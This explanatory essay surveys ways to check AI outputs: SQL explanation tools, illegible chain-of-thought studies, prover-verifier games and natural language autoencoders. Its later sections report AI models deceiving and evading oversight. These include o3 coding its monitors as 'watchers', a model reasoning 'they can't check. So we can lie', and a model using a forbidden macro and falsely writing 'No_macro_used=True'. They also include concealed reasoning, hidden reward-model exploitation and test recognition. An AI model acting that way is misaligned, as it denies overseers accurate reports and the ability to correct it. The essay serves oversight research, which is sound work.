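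Sometimes no query is right because the database lacks the necessary data. One question asked which recording company was founded earliest, but the database recorded only when each orchestra was founded. The expert query returned the recording company of the oldest orchestra. A student pointed out the problem in a comment, but neither Spider nor APEL had a way to mark a question as unanswerable.

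Zhong and colleagues designed their method for labelling training data, but the rule for choosing examples can also help someone who is asking a database her own question. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose which clarification to request when a user's question has several plausible readings. The manager could answer a question such as "Should a customer with exactly two orders count?" more quickly than she could choose between tables of results. But she would have to trust that the system had connected her answer to the right query, whereas when she chooses between results, running the queries makes that connection.

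### A sentence for each clause

The manager could also read a description of the query. If a language model writes it, the model may describe the query she wanted instead of the one she got, which would be a concealed error. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, avoid this by using fixed rules. Their program splits a query into its clauses and turns each one into a sentence according to SQL's grammar. In that style, a description of the manager's faulty query might read:

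1. In table orders.
2. Split the data into groups based on the customer.
3. Keep the groups where the number of records is greater than 2.
4. Return the customer.

The rules don't use her question, so it can't change the third sentence to "at least 2". The same clause always produces the same sentence. Tian and colleagues say the translation is guaranteed to be accurate, but that depends on the rules being right, as with the grammars in Grammatical Framework. They also say that a developer could have GPT-4 write the explanations instead, but that would lose the guarantee.

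SQLucid also connects the sentences to the data. When the user points at the name of a table or column, the program highlights it in the database. When she clicks on a step, the program runs the query up to that step and shows the resulting rows. These *intermediate results* come from the query itself, so a badly worded sentence can't change them.

She can also correct a step by rewriting its sentence, which a language model then uses to generate a new clause. In tests, the generated clauses matched the expected ones exactly 90.6% of the time, so she can't rely on her own sentence to know what the new clause does. To check that, she has to read the new explanation that SQLucid generates from the revised query.

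Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a social scientist who asks which airport had the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022. The explanation contains the step "Keep the records where month is January" and doesn't mention the year. She changes the months, adds a step for 2022 and is satisfied with the new result. But those steps only determine the top destination. A later part of the query counts flights to that destination on all dates, which is wrong if she wanted only flights in that quarter. Readers may overlook a missing condition even when every sentence in the explanation is accurate.

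### What SQLucid's users got right

Thirty people compared SQLucid with two other tools, MISP and DIY. MISP gives users multiple-choice questions about uncertain parts of a query, and DIY lets them correct a query through drop-down menus. Half of the participants had never used SQL. Each participant had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks from Spider.

| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
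| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Completed tasks that were correct (%) | 85 | 67 | 56 |
| Confidence in the query, out of 7 | 6.42 | 5.29 | 3.79 |

The first query was right about half the time with each tool, so SQLucid's users fixed many errors. People who had never used SQL got 5.4 tasks right on average, compared with 5.9 for experts. The comparison between tools doesn't show how much of SQLucid's advantage came from understanding the query, because users who spotted an error in another tool may have had no way to correct it.

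The users were also very confident, although 15% of the queries they accepted with SQLucid were wrong. In a second study with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with the sentences alone. Adding highlighting and intermediate results raised accuracy to only 84.3%, but people completed 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9 and felt surer of the results. As in the web-form experiment with back-translation, an aid can raise confidence more than quality.

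Some errors are hard to see even in a perfect description. When one of the researchers tried 100 tasks himself, one of his queries looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database used "France". The description "Keep the records where citizenship is French" sounds right. The intermediate result is more helpful because it would show that the step left no rows.

SQLucid runs each step on the whole real database, because users of an earlier tool were confused when a small sample gave different results from the full data. Its intermediate results therefore have the opposite weakness to small invented databases, since the real data may not contain the case that would reveal an error. If no customer has exactly two orders today, `> 2` and `>= 2` return the same list, and the manager can see the difference only after someone places a second order.

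### Searching for the case that tests miss

Researchers who rate text-to-SQL systems have the same problem. They usually run the system's query and a human-written reference query on one test database and count the answer as correct if the results match. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a database on which the two queries return different results.

Their program, SpotIt, writes the search as a set of logical constraints and gives them to a solver. In one example, one query returns ids above 1 and the other returns ids above 2. For a table with one row, SpotIt calls the unknown id *x*, describes what each query returns for *x*, and requires the results to differ. The solver finds *x* = 2.

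Telling the manager's two queries apart takes an orders table with at least two rows. With one row, no customer can have two orders, so both queries return nothing. With two rows, the solver can give both orders to Ben, and the queries then return different results. SpotIt starts with a limit of one row per table and raises it step by step, to five in the main experiment. This is called *bounded verification*, because it can prove that two queries agree on every database up to a certain size but not beyond it. No program can decide for every pair of queries whether they always agree. With a limit of five rows, SpotIt would miss the difference between "more than 100 orders" and "at least 100 orders".

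Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten text-to-SQL systems and 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Accuracy was 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower than on the usual test. The top-ranked system fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, which put it in third place. On average, SpotIt took less than four seconds to find a database on which two queries gave different results. Raising the row limit from one to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little.

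The lower figures overstate the systems' errors because the human-written reference was often at fault. In a sample of 50 disagreements involving the top-ranked system, the reference was at fault more often than the system's query, which was the main problem in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in another 10%. All ten systems disagreed with the reference on 36 questions that they had seemed to answer correctly, and the reference was faulty in 31 of those.

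One such reference query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, leaving out patients whose test result was "-" or "+-". Because of a mistake in the condition, it left out only those with "-". On the official database, the reference query returned the same date of birth as a system's query. SpotIt exposed the mistake with a patient whose result was "+-".

SpotIt also counts a pair of queries as matching when it runs out of time or can't handle one of them. It could analyse at least 93% of the relevant pairs for each system on BIRD, but only 51% of GPT-5's on the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark.

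An overseer usually has no reference query, just as she has no reference formalization for a new theorem. But the same search could compare the candidate queries with one another and give her a small database showing each disagreement. It would be more dependable than APEL's random search, which can miss differences that need a very specific combination of rows. The databases would first need more natural data, since Zhong and colleagues found that unnatural data confuses people, and one of SpotIt's examples has a patient born on 1 January 1000. Klopfenstein and colleagues suggest letting users' preferences guide the search, which might produce more natural examples.

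### What people check

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people think aloud as they looked for errors in difficult queries. Half of them had used SQL for less than a year, and four for more than six years. They could all read at least some SQL, so they had more ways to check a query than the shop manager has. They could also use ChatGPT for most tasks.

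When verifying a corrected query, 13 of the 16 participants traced it clause by clause, and 13 ran it and looked at the output. Only five inspected intermediate results or isolated a clause to see its effect, and three checked individual rows against the task. Two said they would build a small test database if they had time, and another asked ChatGPT for test cases designed to expose errors. One participant built a small dataset, but used it to understand the faulty query before fixing it. In a typical attempt, people spent 5.5 minutes understanding the problem and 1.3 minutes verifying the solution. In 29% of attempts, they never reached the verification stage.

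With ChatGPT available, participants completed 32 of 43 tasks, and 23 of the 32 solutions were correct. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same queries directly, it corrected them 90–100% of the time. Part of the difference may come from what participants included in their prompts. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task nor any information about the database's columns. Without the task, the model can explain what a query does but can't judge whether it does what the user wanted.

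One experienced participant left the task out because the task might "influence how it interprets the query." This precaution makes sense when a language model writes the description. A model that hasn't seen the manager's question has less reason to read `> 2` as "at least two", and the manager can compare the description with the question herself.

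## Rewriting unreadable reasoning into checkable steps

A program with fixed rules can describe a database query because the query follows the rules of SQL. The reasoning that a language model writes before answering follows no such rules, and it may be unreadable even when it is roughly in English.

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a long stretch of working, before their final answer. Developers train this ability largely with *reinforcement learning*, rewarding the model when its final answer is right. The reward often doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the working, so the working can become unreadable. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model began its work on a chemistry question in ordinary English, but some pages later it wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". It continued like this before giving a clear final answer.

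An overseer could have another model rewrite unreadable reasoning as clear steps. Like any intermediate form, the rewrite may not mean the same thing as the original. For example, a model given "benz Sibelius" will probably write "benzene ring", whether or not the original reasoning depended on one.

### What the unreadable parts contribute

A renderer can safely leave out the strange text if that text has no effect on the model's answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested whether it does, using 14 models and 198 graduate-level science questions. An AI judge scored the reasoning in chunks of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. A score of 3 meant the text was condensed, and a score above 5 meant it was difficult to monitor.

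Ten of the models had learned to reason at length. Six were Claude models, whose reasoning was mostly readable, and the other four all produced illegible reasoning at times. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, almost never did, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The reasoning became less legible as it went on, and illegible text was more common on harder questions.

Jose then took reasoning from QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, cut it off at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, though Jose has also described the result as a 36% increase in wrong answers. The two figures agree if accuracy started at about 68% and dropped by 36 percentage points, which would leave it not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

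The cut removed everything after the first bad chunk, including any readable steps that followed. Stopping a clear argument halfway would also lower accuracy, so the drop shows only that something after the cut mattered, which may not have been the strange words. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each question from QwQ, the legibility of the reasoning barely correlated (0.06) with whether the answer was right. If the strange text were a more powerful way to reason, samples with more of it should have been right more often.

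### Shorthand, noise or a new code

Researchers disagree about what this text is, and the answer affects whether anyone can translate it.

Some unreadable reasoning looks like shorthand. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalized length, drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning gets longer. Yet its abbreviations can take more *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the full words. In puzzles with animal names, it shortens "Fish" to "Fs" and "Dog" to "Dg", and each short form takes two tokens where the full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model seems to have copied the look of human notes rather than developed an efficient notation of its own. Models also sometimes write a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake among people who type Chinese by sound. A renderer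 could probably expand such notes about as well as a colleague could.

Other text looks like noise, such as the phrase "disclaim disclaim vantage" and others like it that OpenAI's o3 wrote. It's hard to see what the repetition adds. Reinforcement learning rewards everything a model wrote before a right answer, including words that contributed nothing, so the model may keep writing them.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on artificial reasoning tasks and found that irrelevant filler text raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse at its main task. The filler doesn't show what the model computed while writing it, so a renderer can't recover that computation by translating the filler.

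The best evidence that a model can develop a new code in its reasoning comes from ordinary words that take on new meanings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI followed o3 through part of its training, before any safety training. The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it. Researchers had to review a lot of reasoning by hand to notice this because a sentence about a scoreboard looks normal, unlike an obvious oddity such as "disclaim disclaim". A judge of legibility would pass the sentence, and a renderer that didn't know the new meaning would give the overseer a clear sentence about a literal scoreboard.

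A few words with shifted meanings are enough to mislead an overseer who is looking for signs that a model is reasoning about its monitors. They are still far from a new language, and intuitive judgements about strange text are weak evidence of one.

Less is known about the reasoning of models from 2026, because most companies publish only summaries of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

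OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Reasoning can therefore become less useful to an overseer while staying readable. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts also worry Astra's architecture will encourage companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read because it is never written down.

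### Legibility and coverage

Reasoning can be readable and still leave out steps, so Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score two properties separately, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether it contains every step that person would need to reach the answer. A full derivation in Chinese, written for someone who asked in English, could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A clear English paragraph that skips the calculation would score well on legibility and badly on coverage.

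Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reasoning. To check its scores, Emmons and colleagues damaged good reasoning on purpose. Replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. They then scored five models' reasoning on difficult questions, including only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. All five models averaged over 97% of the maximum for legibility and over 95% for coverage.

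DeepSeek-R1, one of the five, scored 99.2% for legibility, which is hard to reconcile with Jose's results. Leaving out wrong answers probably removed some of the most confused reasoning, and the two judges worked from different instructions. A strong judge may also be able to follow text that a person could not.

Coverage is close to completeness, but it measures reasoning against what a reader needs rather than what the model computed. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether reasoning reflects the model's internal process. A renderer could raise the coverage score by adding steps the model never took.

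### What a weaker reader can use

A capable judge can fill a gap in an argument without noticing. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoid this by testing whether the reasoning helps a much weaker model.

They take reasoning that led to a right answer, show the weak model only the opening, let it finish the problem, and record whether it succeeds. Then they repeat this with longer and longer openings. If μ(*x*) is the share of problems that the weak model solves after seeing the first *x* percent, and *X* is the set of lengths tested, then

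transfer utility = (1/|*X*|) × Σ μ(*x*).

Suppose the weak model solves 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the problems after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The score is the average, 60%. If the hard step is missing and the answer appears only at the end, the figures might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, for a score of 40%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th in transfer utility, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with an accuracy of 70%. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), and models with longer reasoning tended to have higher. Reasoning that gives away the answer early would also score well, so they repeated the analysis using only the openings that didn't yet contain the answer, and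 the ranking stayed much the same.

Emmons and colleagues had scored GPT-OSS-120B at 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. Both results can be right, since a strong judge can follow steps that are too large for a weak reader. A test with a reader at the overseer's own level is more relevant if she wants to know whether she could check the reasoning herself.

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. On competition mathematics, reasoning from models with high transfer utility was much easier to check. The correlation between a model's transfer utility and the share of alerts that were justified was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared once they controlled for length. A reader can check arithmetic by redoing it, but needs prior knowledge to judge a claim about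 a chemical reaction. The readers were all language models, so people might find different reasoning easy or hard to check. The correlations also don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its work easier to check.

### Training the solver to convince a weak checker

OpenAI had tried in 2024 to train for checkability directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to primary-school mathematics problems, not for checkability. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility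 of language model outputs* (2024).

The remedy was a game between a strong *prover*, which writes solutions, and a weak *verifier*, which scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. After each round, a new verifier is trained on the solutions so far, including the wrong ones that the previous verifier scored highly, so that the same tricks no longer work.

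In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 times 9 as 36. A solution from a later round had correct arithmetic but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which led to an answer of 75. That mistake is harder to see because the reader has to go back to the question to find it.

By the end of this training, people could judge the prover's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote beforehand. But its accuracy had risen only about half as much as it would have with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

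The verifier also had to be smaller than the prover, but not too small. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, possibly because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because such a capable verifier did not reward clearer explanations.

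Kirchner and colleagues saw a drawback in using the same text both to solve a problem and to convince a reader. Training a model to make that text look good could reduce its accuracy and teach it to hide its intentions. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to rewrite that reasoning as a readable proof.

### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee (2026) carried out that suggestion in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a *solver* to give right answers and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* (the renderer here) rewrites the solver's working into a form that a weak verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's answer even if wrong. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. It receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

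For each problem, the two translators together earn

½ × [*r*(*v*, *same*) + *r*(*v*′, *wrong*)].

Here *v* and *v*′ are the verifier's scores for the ordinary and the sneaky rewrite. *Same* is 1 if the ordinary rewrite ends with the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and *wrong* is 1 if the sneaky rewrite ends with a wrong answer. The function *r* always gives a higher reward to a rewrite that meets its condition than to one that doesn't. Among rewrites that meet it, the reward increases with the verifier's score. The verifier learns to score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

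Kim and Lee analyze an ideal version of this game, in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the translators respond as well as possible. They prove that at equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every rewrite with a right answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one.

A verifier that classified everything correctly would make no mistakes, so the verifier at equilibrium makes none on the rewrites it sees. No wrong solution can fool it, because the sneaky translator would produce that solution and the verifier would then make a mistake. A translator that changed the solver's answer would get a lower reward, so it keeps the answer.

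The proof assumes that someone knows the right answer to every training problem and that a verifier could classify every solution perfectly. A small model can't do that, and one that could would have little need for an explanation. The theorem also puts no condition on the steps, because it counts a solution as correct whenever the final answer is correct. If the verifier could already identify 45 as the age of Shawna's father, a translator could satisfy the theorem by writing only "45". In practice, the incentive to write readable steps has to come from the verifier's weakness. It is reasonable to expect the translator to do better by showing work the verifier can follow, since the verifier can't solve the problem alone, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

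In the experiment, the solver and translator both started from Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and the verifier was smaller. The test had 1,024 primary-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. The lead of about 35 points over the ordinary game probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee note that the prover in that game had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which may explain much of its poor result.

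The evidence that the rewrites are easier to check is weaker. The rewrites became shorter and more structured over the two rounds of training, and the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find solutions that fooled the verifier. Kim and Lee didn't test the rewrites on people. The solver's work was school mathematics, and a translator that can rewrite it clearly may fail on reasoning like R1's.

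Because the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, about 43% of the rewrites in the test ended with a wrong answer. In those cases the overseer reads a tidy argument for a false conclusion, and only a good check of the steps will keep her from accepting it. In training, Kim and Lee gave a lower reward to a highly convincing rewrite than to a mildly convincing one when the solver was wrong, but that too requires problems with known answers.

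They call a rewrite faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker condition than matching the solver's reasoning. Suppose the solver made two mistakes that cancelled out and still reached 45. A translator that wrote correct steps to 45 would count as faithful even though it hid both errors. GPT-6 Astra hid an error in a similar way when it replaced a wrong factorization with a correct one in Lean. Researchers could test for this using Oksanen's method with the farm manuals. They would plant an error in the solver's working, leave the final answer unchanged and check whether the error remains in the rewrite.

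### When the real reasoning matters

A rewritten argument can be valid without being the reasoning that produced the answer, and the original text may not be that reasoning either. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, summarizes earlier experiments in which models misreported what had influenced their answers, sometimes gave the same answer after researchers had cut short or corrupted their reasoning, and usually didn't mention hints they had exploited. Rewriting the text can introduce further differences between it and the computation that produced the answer.

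None of this matters if the overseer only wants to know how old Shawna's father is. 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, regardless of how the solver reached the answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility for this purpose and explicitly ignore how the prover reasoned.

But the overseer must be able to check every step. If an argument about a chemical reaction or a business plan rests on claims she can't verify, she is partly trusting the solver, so it matters whether the solver had good grounds for them. Its actual reasoning also matters if she wants to know whether the solver will be right next time. If the solver remembered the answer from its training data, the translator could still write a flawless derivation, and she would credit the solver with a skill it may not have.

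A valid argument cannot replace a model's original reasoning in an audit of its motives. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to fill in a survey privately and then give a copy to a safety board. Its reasoning included "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie". A translator rewarded for keeping the answer and convincing a verifier gets no reward for preserving that line. The rewrite could give a sensible justification for every survey answer and omit the only evidence of deception.

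An auditor therefore needs the original text, and even that may not be enough. OpenAI found cases where a model took a misaligned action and its written reasoning didn't directly show why. Kim and Lee's arrangement still has an advantage here over training the solver to be convincing, because training the translator puts no pressure on the solver's own text. A developer could give the rewrite to people who check answers and keep the raw reasoning for auditors. An auditor who can't read that text would need a different translator that stays as literal as possible and marks "benz Sibelius" as unclear instead of guessing what it means.

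## Describing a model's internal states in text

An auditor who can't follow or doesn't trust a model's written reasoning can examine the model's activations instead. These are lists of numbers, so she needs a renderer to describe them in words. Nobody can read activations well enough to check the description directly, which makes this a practical case of Christiano's Klingon problem.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to check English descriptions of a model's activations, which people cannot read directly. Their method, the *natural language autoencoder*, uses two models (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One turns an activation into an English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must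 have kept much of the information.

### How the autoencoder learns

The *verbalizer* starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a single activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* is a second copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads only those passages and computes an activation from them. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

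‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns to bring *ĥ* closer to *h* for the descriptions it receives. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is

1 − (average squared distance) / (average squared distance when always guessing the mean activation).

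A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that always guesses the mean scores 0. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

Unlike a back-translation check, this round trip starts and ends with the unreadable internal state, so training is more likely to penalize a description that omits something important.

However, the objective does not require readable English. A plain copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and describe what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

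A penalty during the main training kept the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended up producing garbled text even as their scores rose. The descriptions are therefore readable because training began with the summaries, which were one model's guesses about another.

### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the text descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue for it. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

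In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported this explanation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this method counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding in which the model never voiced any suspicion. It counted 26% of transcripts from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

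These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how often the model believes it is being tested, because sampling more positions would raise them. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

The hardest trial was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of *reward models*, the systems that rate answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that reward models give such recipes higher ratings. An AI auditor won if it found the motive behind dozens of such habits. According to Anthropic, an auditor without access to the training data won 12–15% of the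 time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for examining activations.

That is a large improvement, although the auditor still failed more than five-sixths of the time. Success also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

### Invented details

Many descriptions contain plainly false claims. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The false claims usually relate to the text's subject, and claims about the general theme are right more often than names or quotations. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring positions.

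Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, and the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to read for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. Describing every position also becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

An auditor can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but she has no such record for a claim about what the model was planning.

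### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their criticism on this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose a description reads: "This state responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half *identifies* the activation by placing it among others that occur near such words, and the second *characterizes* it by making a claim about what it does.

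If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the first half of a description, deleting the second half doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second half with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't lower the score either if it didn't change the reconstruction. Reconstruction therefore tests *sufficiency*, meaning whether the description contains enough to recover the activation, and not whether the description is faithful.

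Researchers can test what an activation does by changing it and observing how the model responds. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, which answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The substitution would probably have failed if the first feature hadn't represented Texas.

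Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend independent checks and used them in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where auditors need them most. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions suggested that it wanted to mislead a grader. The transcript shows the macro and the false line, but there is no record of the intention.

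There is more evidence about whether the model recognises tests. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often or equally often. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the rate of these mentions rose or fell accordingly. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts could behave the same way.

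### Editing the description to change the behaviour

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which editing a description changed what the model did. In one, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and a description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits and carrots in the description with mice and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

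The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original even-number behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

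These results show that a characterizing word can change the reconstruction, and that the word's meaning can predict what the model will do. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they note that the evidence came from changing the model's activation and watching its answers. A misleading word that produced the same reconstruction would have scored just as high. They also suggest that the added difference may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence of what the model believed beforehand.

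Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but the reconstructor is still valuable because an auditor can use it to test individual claims, as they propose. She would edit one claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

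A true claim can also fail this test. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with one reconstructed from the mouse description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed Haiku 3.5's rhyme when applied at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

### Changing one claim at a time

Several studies have measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one by one and found that removing true ones usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. The difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. All of these claims were about the input text, so the result doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

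Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, by replacing claims in its descriptions with false alternatives instead of deleting them. A claim counted as *grounded* if changing it made the reconstruction clearly worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions made the reconstruction only a little worse, while hiding their content words ruined it. Most of the score therefore seems to have come from the general subject of the text.

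The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related control, a topic known to be in the activation showed up only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still small.

A claim may be true without being grounded, since the reconstructor may not use it. But Dingeto also trained *probes*, simple decoders that extract particular facts directly from the activations. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer probably filled in much of the detail because it was missing from the activation.

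In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor could distinguish between competing descriptions. The test used the reconstructor to turn each description into an activation and checked which came closest to the real one. The autoencoder's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than copies with one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that second result could easily be luck.

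The test treats the autoencoder's description as true, although some of its claims were probably invented. If a claim was false before it was altered, there was no reason for the original to score better than the altered version, so 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's ability. But the reconstructor had advantages over a human auditor, because it could compare each candidate with the real activation and had been trained together with the verbalizer. Both studies used small models, and the autoencoders for the Claude models may do better.

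### Private meanings

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can end up using words with meanings that nobody else shares. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a lantern, and the reconstructor learns to turn "mirror" back into the activation for a lantern. The reconstruction succeeds, but the text misleads the auditor into thinking the activation represents a mirror. Back-translation has the same weakness when one system's errors cancel out on the way back.

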